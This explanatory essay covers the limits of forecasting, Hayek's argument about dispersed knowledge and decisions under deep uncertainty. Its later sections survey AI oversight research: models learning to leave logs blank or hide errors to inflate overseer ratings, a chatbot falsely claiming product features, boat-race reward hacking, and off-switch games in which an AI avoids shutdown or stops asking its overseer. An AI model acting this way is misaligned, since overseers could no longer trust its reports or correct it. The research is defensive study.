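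A poor score shows only how much certain methods could extract from certain data, so it does not establish a limit either. The Dutch registers made births look less predictable than they are because they contained no data on people's intentions. To argue for a limit, researchers need to know something about how the outcome arises, such as the part chance plays in conception or how fast small errors grow in a chaotic system.

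Some of the missing information does not exist when the forecast is made. A survey at age nine can't record a death that happens years later, though it might record an illness that makes one more likely. Shortening the time between the survey and the outcome would help more than enlarging the survey. Anyone who looked into Charles's basement that term could have predicted his grades. Lundberg and colleagues therefore expect better predictions over very short periods, and for outcomes that change slowly enough that an earlier measurement is a good guide.

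Forecasting tournaments are limited in what they can show about individual lives. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the questions settled so far are mostly those with the shortest time horizons. An AI system that is excellent at predicting next month's events might be no better than anyone else at predicting a nine-year-old's grades at 15, and the tests described here do not show whether it would be.

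Some decisions don't require predictions about individuals. A school district, for example, can plan how many tutors to hire without knowing which children will need them. In the group where half the children later have a grade average of 2 and half have 4, nobody can tell which child will struggle, but if the children's outcomes are independent, the average for 1,000 of them will fall between 2.94 and 3.06 about 95 per cent of the time.

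Other decisions depend on what would happen under each option, which is harder to forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance does little to help an official judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, but that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. For example, streets with more police may have more crime because the city sends officers where crime is already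 high. A forecaster could then correctly predict more crime wherever there are more police, even though adding officers to any given street would reduce it.

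## Deciding when knowledge is scattered or a case is unforeseen

People often have to act before anyone can forecast the results well. The information they need may be scattered among thousands of other people, the odds may be unknown, or the outcome that matters may be one nobody has thought of.

### Hayek's argument against central planning

In the 1930s and 1940s, economists disagreed about whether a government board could run a whole economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that it could not, because it could never gather the knowledge it needed. The argument, including parts that he and others developed later, has four premises:

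- Much of the knowledge that matters is local. It concerns particular people, places and moments, and usually only the people on the spot have it.
- It goes out of date quickly.
- Some of it is tacit, which means that people use it but cannot fully put it into words.
- Some of it does not exist until people make choices.

Hayek concluded that the people who have the knowledge should make the decisions that depend on it.

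One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper knows which ship has room this week, but an official at a ministry does not. Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he thought the shipper's kind of knowledge could not reach a central board as statistics. Statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

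This knowledge is also useful only for a short time. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because circumstances change. When a supplier fails to deliver, a factory needs another one at once, and it might have to stop production if it waited for a board to approve the switch.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge, which he summed up as "we can know more than we can tell". Hayek's essay does not use the word "tacit". Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings, but she could not list everything she noticed.

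The 1945 essay only hints at the premise about choices. Cosmos Institute illustrates it with the Walkman. Sony's market research suggested no demand for a tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, and it sold. No planner could have collected the demand figures beforehand, since people wanted a Walkman partly because they had seen one.

Leaving decisions to local people creates another problem, because someone who knows her own factory well may know little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer was the price system. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and canneries use less tin. Their managers do not need to know whether a mine closed or another industry found a new use for tin, because they should save tin in either case. Hayek did not claim that these adjustments are perfect, and he noted that the system works less well when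 prices are rigid.

### Whether AI could gather the knowledge

In *The AI Calculation Debate*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) argues that AI faces much the same problem as central planners. He says that no AI system could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, or in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the 2008 election. He attributes this to a lack of adequate data, not to randomness. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he also cites the poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge. Another of his examples is whether two people will fall in love, which may depend on anything from their childhoods to that morning's weather.

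In *Imperfect Oracle*, Sunstein (2025) accepts that AI can avoid both human bias and "noise", his term for unwanted variation in people's judgements. Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not* reports a talk in which he cited a study of bail decisions in which only 10 per cent of judges did better than an algorithm. Courts have records of what happened to earlier defendants, but there are no comparable records for predicting a revolution or who will become a pop star.

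Hayek was mostly writing about facts that somebody had, such as a shipper's knowledge of a half-empty ship. Many of Sunstein's examples concern facts that nobody had. In 2005, for instance, no record company or fan knew how famous Taylor Swift would become. Such examples show that some things are hard for anyone to predict, but not that a central planner would do worse than a market, because the people in the market could not have predicted them either. The list of algorithms' limits in Sunstein's earlier *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) is closer to Hayek's argument. It includes their lack of local knowledge, along with the difficulty of foreseeing social interactions, moods, hidden preferences and sudden shocks. Sunstein left open to what extent more data would help.

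Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the opposing case. They agree that useful knowledge starts out scattered but argue that it doesn't have to stay that way. Companies can now record sales, vehicle movements and conversations in great detail, and an AI model can learn from recordings of skilled people at work even if those people cannot explain what they do. AI can also process this information much faster than a human manager, so it matters less that local knowledge goes out of date.

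They support this with a model of a company that has a headquarters and several local managers, such as a chain of cafés. Either headquarters owns the cafés or each manager owns her own. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she would still benefit if she and headquarters fell out. If she can't pass this knowledge on, the chain does better when she owns the café, as Hayek would expect. If headquarters can acquire the knowledge, central ownership of a two-café chain is better whenever

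g > 1 + 3a.

Here g is the number of times more productive a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and a compares her productivity alone with her productivity with headquarters but without that coordination. If she would be half as productive alone, central ownership is sure to be better once coordination makes her extra effort more than 2.5 times as productive. It may also be better below that level, because the condition leaves out some of the benefits to headquarters.

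A larger chain may have more cafés than headquarters can track. Suppose it has ten cafés and a is 0.2. If headquarters can track only five of them, coordination has to make effort about 2.5 times as productive to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters track all ten, coordination only has to make effort 1.24 times as productive.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to companies that have already centralised such decisions. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one would stock. The four largest firms' share of US retail sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

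These examples show that a company can plan for thousands of its own shops. They are weaker evidence that an economy can be planned, because Walmart still buys from suppliers and sells to customers at market prices, and can see what its competitors charge. Growing concentration in retail may also have other causes.

The economist Avi Goldfarb raises another objection in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. Headquarters also has tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, and AI could make it available to local managers. A restaurant owner might then forecast demand and manage stock well enough to leave the franchise. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one company can support broad conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He seems right that knowledge can move from headquarters to local managers too. Making knowledge easier to move does not determine who should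 use it. In the café model, that also depends on how much there is to gain from coordination.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone can record local and tacit knowledge in time to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI increasingly makes this possible. They concede that people may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, and that some decisions have to be local because signals take time to travel. A rover on Mars, for example, can't wait for instructions from Earth. They expect such exceptions to shrink, but they assume AI that can do all the cognitive work people do.

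Self-driving cars support their view of tacit knowledge. Cosmos Institute acknowledges that Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory alone can't teach, and that machines now drive well. It argues that a bank manager's judgement is different because she has to interpret people's intentions. That may be so, but the essay offers no test of whether an AI system with video of the same meetings would judge loans worse than she does.

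Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have a weaker answer to the premise that people create some knowledge by choosing. An AI system might have thought of the Walkman, but it would still have had to put some on sale to find out who would buy one. A planner could run such trials too, as long as people were free to refuse the product. But a single planner might try fewer kinds of product than many competing companies would, and its mistakes could affect everyone, whereas entrepreneurs who guess wrong lose mostly their own money.

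Central planning could also reduce the knowledge it depends on. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains that people usually acquire general knowledge while learning about their own circumstances, and so add to what others can use. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI gives people good personal advice and they put less effort into learning. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut back sharply enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the personal advice stays good. In this model, more accurate AI advice can leave people worse off. Nobody yet knows whether people would cut back that sharply.

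Even a planner with all the necessary knowledge might use it badly. In a Project Syndicate column, the economist Daron Acemoglu cites the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He writes that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible.

### Choosing when nobody knows the odds

Even after people have gathered all the information they can, they may not know how likely each outcome is. Suppose a baker owns an empty shop. She can open a second bakery there (option A), which will earn 100 if it succeeds and lose 50 if it fails, in thousands of euros. Or she can rent the shop out (option B) and receive 20 for certain. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of opening the bakery is

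100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50.

In a casino she would know p. Here she knows only that it lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8.

She could use the midpoint of the range, 0.55. Opening the bakery is then worth 32.5, so she should choose A. Or she could judge each option by the worst odds in the range. At 0.3, opening the bakery is worth −5, so she should choose B.

Both rules have weaknesses. Nothing makes the midpoint more likely than any other value, and it would have been different if the baker had drawn the range slightly differently. The worst-case rule can be far too cautious because it uses only the lowest odds. If she followed it, she would rent the shop out even for a rent of only 1, though opening the bakery might be worth 70.

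A less extreme rule is to minimise the largest regret, meaning the most she could lose by picking the worse option. If she opens the bakery and the chance of success is 0.3, she is 25 worse off on average than if she had rented the shop out. If she rents it out and the chance is 0.8, she is 50 worse off on average than if she had opened the bakery, so this rule favours opening.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, use a method called robust decision-making for problems like this. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013), analysts use a computer to test several possible plans against many plausible futures, rather than starting from a best estimate of the future. They then look for the conditions in which a plan fails to meet its goals, and try to improve the plan. In *Defense Resource Planning Under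 Uncertainty* (2016), Lempert, Warren and colleagues applied the method to choosing a mix of munitions. They note that it can help planners design strategies that change as events unfold.

The baker can first find where the ranking of her options changes. Opening the bakery is worth 20 when p, the chance of success, is 70/150, or about 0.47, so she only needs to know whether p is above or below that. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, recommends a similar step when people disagree about values as well as facts. Analysts look for the combinations of views that most affect the ranking, then for actions that do well across a wide range of them.

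She can also look for a better plan. Suppose she could run a market stall for a month at a cost of 5, and 80 per cent of the time the stall would correctly indicate whether the bakery will succeed. If the stall does well, she opens the bakery, and if not, she rents the shop out. The expected value of this plan is 78p + 1.

| Plan | p = 0.3 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the bakery | −5 | 32.5 | 70 |
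| Rent the shop out | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Try a stall first | 24.4 | 43.9 | 63.4 |

The stall is better than renting at every chance of success in the range, and never more than 6.6 worse than opening the bakery straight away. So the baker can make a better decision without first working out the odds. In practice, the stall might be less informative, or the tenant might not wait a month.

Robust decision-making avoids much of the worst-case rule's excessive caution because it lets analysts prefer a plan that does well in most futures to one that is best only in the worst. But they still have to decide which futures are plausible and how good a result must be. No plan may be good enough if they include every disaster they can imagine, and leaving out the unlikely ones still requires a rough judgement of probability.

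Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems such as climate change. This is a good reason not to delay action to wait for a precise forecast, but even imprecise forecasts can be useful. If an AI system could reliably place the baker's chance of success between 0.5 and 0.6, she would know that opening the bakery was better than renting. Narrowing the range only to between 0.4 and 0.7 would not settle the question.

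### Possibilities that nobody listed

None of these rules accounts for a possibility that the baker has not thought of. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an infestation at the new shop will force her to close both bakeries, at a cost of 400. At the midpoint odds, opening the second bakery is then worth only about 10.9, so she should rent the shop out. If she has not thought of an infestation, she will still calculate 32.5 and open the bakery.

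The worst-case rule would have led her to the better choice here, but only by luck. She treats the rent as certain only because she has not considered that the tenant might go bankrupt or flood the building. A computer simulation can reveal combinations of events that analysts did not expect, but it can combine only the factors they put into it. People can ask colleagues or an AI system to suggest more possibilities, but they cannot know when the list is complete.

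Some precautions help the baker with many problems, including ones she hasn't thought of. She can keep some savings, start with a one-year lease, or avoid borrowing against her first shop. These precautions have a price, since savings earn less than a successful bakery would.

A decision-maker may also overlook a possibility when a colleague has the relevant facts. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes a software developer who knows that a program keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, but sees this as a technical trade-off. Her manager knows who the users are and what could harm them, but doesn't know about the 72 hours, so neither of them sees a privacy problem. In a market, buyers can learn of a tin shortage from the rising price, but the company has no similar signal to alert the developer or her manager.

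Gogoll argues that companies cannot solve this with ethics training alone or a reporting channel alone. The developer has to recognise that the fact matters, pass it on to someone who can act on it, and be believed when she speaks about something outside her usual role. He supports the argument with earlier studies of technology companies and a simple formal model, but does not test a combined solution.

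### An AI system's goal as an incomplete contract

Designers of AI systems face the same difficulty when they specify what a system should do. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to get a high score from a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to its actions. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's points. The system learned to circle around the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

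*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every situation, but economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can rarely write one. Even an agreement that seems clear, such as a farmer's promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

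Contracts have gaps for several reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find counterparts to most of them in AI design. Neither contract writers nor AI designers can think of everything, and both may decide that covering another unlikely case is not worth the effort. A contract may leave out things a court could not verify, and designers may leave out aims they do not know how to turn into a reward. Both may plan to fill some gaps later, when they know more, although an AI system already in use could do harm in the meantime. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

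Economists have found that when a contract can't reward everything that matters, it may be better to reward the measurable part less. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, designers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly more easily than for being considerate to other drivers. They may have to weaken the reward for speed so it doesn't overwhelm the less reliable reward for courtesy.

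This reduces the damage from gaps that designers know about. For unforeseen gaps, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield look at how people deal with incomplete contracts. In an example they take from earlier AI research, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases.

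She does this because a contract includes more than its written terms. Courts fill gaps with implied terms, and customs fill them less formally. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. She and her employer both know this when they make the agreement, so they can safely leave a great deal unsaid. Relatedly, Hayek observed that people constantly follow rules they do not fully understand, and so benefit from knowledge they do not have.

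Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any reliable way to align AI systems with human values will also need to draw on norms and institutions outside the reward function. They want AI systems to be able to predict what a community would consider wrong in a particular situation, and to count that against the action. They consider writing all of a community's norms into the system as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, a rule against breaking vases would be wrong if the boxes a robot was carrying held medical equipment that injured people urgently needed, but it might be right again if those people regarded the vase as sacred.

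Current systems are probably better at making that prediction than the robot in this example. A language model's training text includes a lot about other people's property, so the model could usually predict that the vase matters. But a system that can describe the norm correctly might still knock over the vase if its training rewarded only speed in moving boxes.

It is also hard to give an AI system the reasons people have for respecting norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that fines and lost reputation do not transfer easily to machines. They suggest building in a counterpart to guilt, so that the system counts a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge an action wrongful. This would work only as well as the system predicts those judgments, and designers cannot test its predictions on situations they have not imagined.

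Norms are least helpful when a situation is new to everyone or when communities disagree. Courts can settle such cases, but usually only after the damage is done. An AI system could instead stop and ask a person what to do, although that person may know less about the situation than the system.

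## Overseeing an AI system that has seen more than its overseer

An AI system that stops to ask a person what to do has often seen things the person has not. The programmer in the earlier example saw little of how the system repaired the code. The same gap affects training, because people often judge a system's work without seeing how the system did it.

### Training from human feedback

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person compares two of a model's outputs and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how much people value an output. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher.

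The usual theory treats people's choices as slightly noisy. If a person values two pieces of work at G₁ and G₂, then

P(picks the first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

where β measures how consistent the person is. If β is 1, she picks a piece of work worth 2 more than its rival about 88 per cent of the time. Developers can also reason backwards from how often she picks each piece to how much more she values it. With enough comparisons they can work out all her values up to a constant, which is enough to find the behaviour she would like best.

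This works only if she sees everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when she doesn't. In its model, she sees a record of the work, such as a log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and scores the work by its average value under that belief. Training therefore rewards the AI for what she believes happened, whether or not it did.

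*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early example from 2017. People trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging videos of its movements. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, so the people judging the videos rewarded the wrong movement.

### How a blank record can score well

Suppose an AI system does a task that succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5 and failure −5. The system can keep a full record or leave the record blank. Leaving it blank lowers the total value by 1 because people may need the record later. An overseer who sees a blank record thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the task succeeded.

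If the system keeps full records, the overseer scores every run correctly and the average is 0. If it leaves them blank, she gives every run

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) − 1 = 3.

But the task still succeeds only half the time, so the true average is −1. Training that raises her scores will teach the system to leave its records blank.

A system that has seen the result before it writes the record can score even higher. If it records successes in full and leaves failures blank, it scores 5 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 4, while the true average is −0.5.

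The overseer doesn't have to be very gullible for this to happen. If she thinks a blank record means success more than 60 per cent of the time, a system that always leaves the record blank outscores one that keeps full records. If she knew that the system left every record blank, she would put the chance of success at 50 per cent and correctly score the system at −1. Lang and colleagues show that an overseer's scores are right on average if she knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly, but they consider these conditions unrealistic.

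### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which training can go wrong. Both definitions compare the behaviour that scores highest with the behaviour that is truly best.

Deceptive inflation occurs when the overseer's average overestimate of the work and the system's average score both increase. In the example, she scores a failed run with a blank record at 3 when it is worth −6, an overestimate of 9. Half the runs fail, so her average overestimate is 4.5, compared with 0 for full records. This definition doesn't require any intent to deceive.

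Overjustification means that the overseer underestimates the work less on average, but the work is worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting explaining last week's work to an adviser. The adviser gets a more accurate picture of that work, but they have no time left to plan what the student should do next. The student could have explained the work in 15 minutes and used the rest of the hour for planning.

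Their main theorem states that if the highest-scoring behaviour is not truly best, and the best behaviour does not score highest, the highest-scoring behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that, for any behaviour,

average score − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

A behaviour's score minus its true value equals its overestimate minus its underestimate. The highest-scoring behaviour has a higher score and a lower true value than the best behaviour, so it must also have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. A larger overestimate with a higher score is called deceptive inflation, and a smaller underestimate with a lower true value is called overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record.

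Another of their examples can show both problems. An AI system has to install some software, and the installation works half the time. Success is worth 5 and failure −1. The short log records only failures, so if it is empty, either the installation worked or the system never tried. A long log also confirms success, but the overseer finds it a nuisance, which we suppose subtracts 1 from the payoff when the installation works. The trusting overseer in the table thinks an empty log means success 90 per cent of the time, and the suspicious one thinks 10 per cent.

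| Behaviour | True value | Trusting overseer's score | Suspicious overseer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the short log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

An overseer who trusts a silent log trains the system to skip the work, while one who is suspicious of it trains the system to write long logs. No level of trust in between would lead her to favour the short log, although it is the best choice. Skipping the installation always leaves the log silent, while attempting it does so only half the time, so skipping benefits more from any trust she has in silence.

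Becoming more suspicious therefore does not always help, and even where it does, the overseer may have to be very suspicious. In another example, a failure counts as a loss of 5, and hiding the error message adds a loss of 1. Training rewards hiding errors unless she thinks a silent log is at least 83 per cent likely to conceal a failure.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory by training small simulated systems, using a formula in place of a person's choices. The systems' behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted. This confirms the calculations but doesn't show how often the problem occurs with real people, who don't compute average values in this way. In an experiment closer to practice, cited by Lang and Forré, Wen and colleagues found that language models trained from human feedback could mislead people with limited time or expertise into rating their answers and programs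 too highly. Some of those people may have had all the information but been unable to evaluate it, which is a separate problem.

### Why an AI system might accept being switched off

An overseer who can't reliably judge finished work might still prevent harm if the system proposes an action and waits for her answer. But a system that pursues a goal may have a reason not to wait, because she might switch it off, and it usually can't achieve the goal after that.

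*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when waiting for a person's decision would serve an AI system's own goal. In the game, the AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. It aims to benefit the person but is unsure whether the action would.

Suppose an AI is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the person overseeing it. If the AI acts at once, the expected value is 1, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and she knows the action's true value, she allows it when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −8, so the expected value of waiting is 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the AI thinks the action could either help or harm her.

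Waiting helps because the person's decision carries information. If lightning switched the AI off half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only 0.5, so the AI would do better to act.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The AI's goal is the person's benefit, and it does not have some other goal of its own.
- It is unsure whether the action would benefit her.
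- She knows more about this than the AI does and decides accordingly.
- Asking costs nothing.
- The AI cannot get the same information in another way.

If the overseer sometimes makes mistakes, the AI has less reason to wait for her answer. If she is wrong with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 9e, which is better than acting as long as she is wrong less than 44 per cent of the time. But if the AI is 95 per cent sure that the action is worth 10, acting is worth 9.1 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.9e, so waiting is better only if she is wrong less than about 4 per cent of the time.

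Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't let the child switch it off. But an AI can be confident and wrong, and it would then have little reason to ask when it most needed correction. The language models tested on SimpleQA were often overconfident. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for several models of imperfect human decisions, finding that an AI with no uncertainty about what the person wants would disable its off switch.

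The last two assumptions matter as well. In the original example, waiting is worth 4 more than acting, so the AI should stop asking if each request lowers the payoff by more than 4. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raised the problem of other sources of information. An AI with another way to learn what the person wants might disable the switch, find out, and then decide what to do.

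### When each side knows something different

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI may do better by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational and has the same goal as the AI.

In the simplest example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each. If nobody runs it, the value is 0.

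| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. Averaged over the two versions, always asking is worth 1.

The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Running legacy code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0, for an average of 1. When the AI asks about modern code, its overseer refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The whole plan averages 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does as well. If the AI asked about legacy code, she would refuse on version 1.0, where it works, and agree on version 2.0, where it fails.

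If the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI loses nothing by always asking her, even if neither knows the full situation. If the AI knows everything relevant that the person knows, it never needs to ask. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can have surprising effects.

Garber and colleagues changed the values in the example and had the computer run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the person can see only the first digit, the AI does best by always asking, which is worth 1. If she can see the full version number, always asking is worth 1.17, but the best plan is worth 1.33, and under that plan the AI runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. The extra information improves the best result but also gives the AI a reason to ask less often.

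Limited communication can have the same effect. In another example, the AI can distinguish three situations that the person can't, two of them rare. If it can't send her any information, it does best by always asking. If it can send one of two messages, it can act without asking in the common situation and ask only in the rare ones, using the message to tell her which rare situation it is in. With three messages to choose from, it can identify every situation for her, so it can go back to always asking. If each rare situation has a 1 per cent chance, the AI asks every time with no messages, 2 per cent of the time with two, and every time with three.

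The published numbers don't quite prove this, because always asking is worth as much as the new plan when there are two messages. Raising one of the payoffs slightly breaks the tie, so the general result still holds.

The AI asks the person less often only when that raises the payoff, but Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff may leave out some of what the person wants, as contracts leave out some of what the parties want. The person also can't easily tell whether an AI skipped the question for a good reason or because its goal was wrong. Requiring it to ask every time would lower the average payoff by 0.75 in the file example, but she might accept that for the chance to catch a wrong goal.

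Garber and colleagues built these examples to show what is possible, and they leave open whether similar cases are common in practice. They also assume that asking is free, that the AI and the person share a goal, and that the two interact only once.

### Showing overseers more

The most direct response is to give overseers more of the missing information. In the blank-record example, the overseer could check some of the runs herself. If she scored those correctly but still believed that 90 per cent of the unchecked runs had succeeded, she would have to check more than three quarters of the runs to remove the advantage of leaving records blank. But she would also learn from the checks that only half the runs succeed. Once her estimate fell below 60 per cent, full records would score higher even without checks.

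Sometimes the missing information appears only later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers. The training used ratings that a simulated customer gave either right after the conversation or after seeing how the purchase turned out. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. A purchase that didn't meet the customer's needs was worth −1 and no purchase was worth 0. A suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

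When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. When they instead trained it on ratings given after the customer saw the simulated outcome, satisfaction and true value both rose, and the chatbot said that none of the products had 8K resolution. Chatbots trained this way also did better on the TruthfulQA benchmark, although their training covered only shopping.

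This is good evidence that delayed feedback can correct the problem, at least in small models. A larger language model played the customers in training, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would reward false claims. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with people, and found that training the model on simulated outcomes improved both participants' satisfaction and the quality of their choices.

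The method requires a good enough simulation of what happens after the chatbot gives advice. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation may contain errors as long as the advice can't influence those errors, because the chatbot then gains nothing by making outcomes sound better than they are. Simulating a purchase is easy when a table lists every product's features. Simulating the results of career advice would be much harder, because even detailed surveys predict people's lives poorly.

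Another approach gives the full record of an AI system's actions to a second AI system. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained this second system, the monitor, to search the record and report any deception. A third model, the verifier, checks each report against the record. It rewards the monitor for correct reports, penalises it for false reports and missed deception, and deducts points from the first system for confirmed deception.

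The penalty has to outweigh what the system gains by deceiving people. In the blank-record example, the system gains 3 per run by always leaving the record blank, and half the runs fail. The penalty for each exposed failure must be more than 6 if the monitor exposes every hidden failure, and more than 18 if it exposes only one in three.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in role-play, search and web shopping tasks. In role-play, it was 26.0 per cent better at reducing deception than the strongest alternative. Success without deception was 15.3 per cent higher on search questions and 39.8 per cent higher in web shopping. The improvement persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one, which matters because developers may not have a monitor as capable as the system it checks.

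The proof that honest behaviour will result holds if the verifier's average score for any report is always off by less than half the monitor's reward. This condition is demanding, because one kind of deception that the verifier always misses would break it. The monitor also needs a complete record, so the method can't expose anything the system did outside the log.

### Modelling what overseers believe

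Developers could instead leave the overseer's view as it is and account for it when they interpret her feedback. If they know she thinks the robot hand is holding the ball, they can treat her approval as approval of holding the ball, even if the hand is only in front of it.

Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with learning that takes the overseer's beliefs into account, using four versions of their installation examples. Ordinary RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them, and the other method found it in three. They regard one of those three successes as luck, because the feedback in that case was compatible with more than one set of values.

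In the case that failed, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the system had arranged to hide errors. So however much feedback the overseer gave, her choices couldn't show how much she minded the system doing this when the installation worked.

The method also requires developers to know what she believes. Lang and colleagues prove that if feedback would reveal her values when developers know her beliefs exactly, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values. But nobody could write down the probability an overseer assigns to every possible sequence of events in a complicated task. Lang and Forré therefore describe her beliefs using a few features she cares about, such as whether the software works and whether the log is short.

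Suppose she values working software at *a* and a short log at *b*. One short log leaves her 90 per cent sure that the software works, so she scores it 0.9*a* + *b*. Another short log leaves her 50 per cent sure, so she scores it 0.5*a* + *b*. If the scores are 5.5 and 3.5, *a* must be 5 and *b* must be 1. But if every log were equally short and left her equally sure, the scores couldn't separate the two values. Lang and Forré work out when feedback varies enough to separate them.

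They also show that developers don't need to know exactly which features she uses, as long as their list of features can express hers. They suggest that developers might find such a list inside a large AI model, but haven't tested this. Li and colleagues object that people have to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks.

Measures based on a listener's beliefs have had some success in conversations with a limited set of facts. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared measures of deception in widely used models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The measure that most closely matched people's ratings was how far a listener's beliefs were from the truth. The paper also describes using further training to reduce deception. Such a measure requires someone to know what is true, and an overseer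 often doesn't.

### Asking before acting

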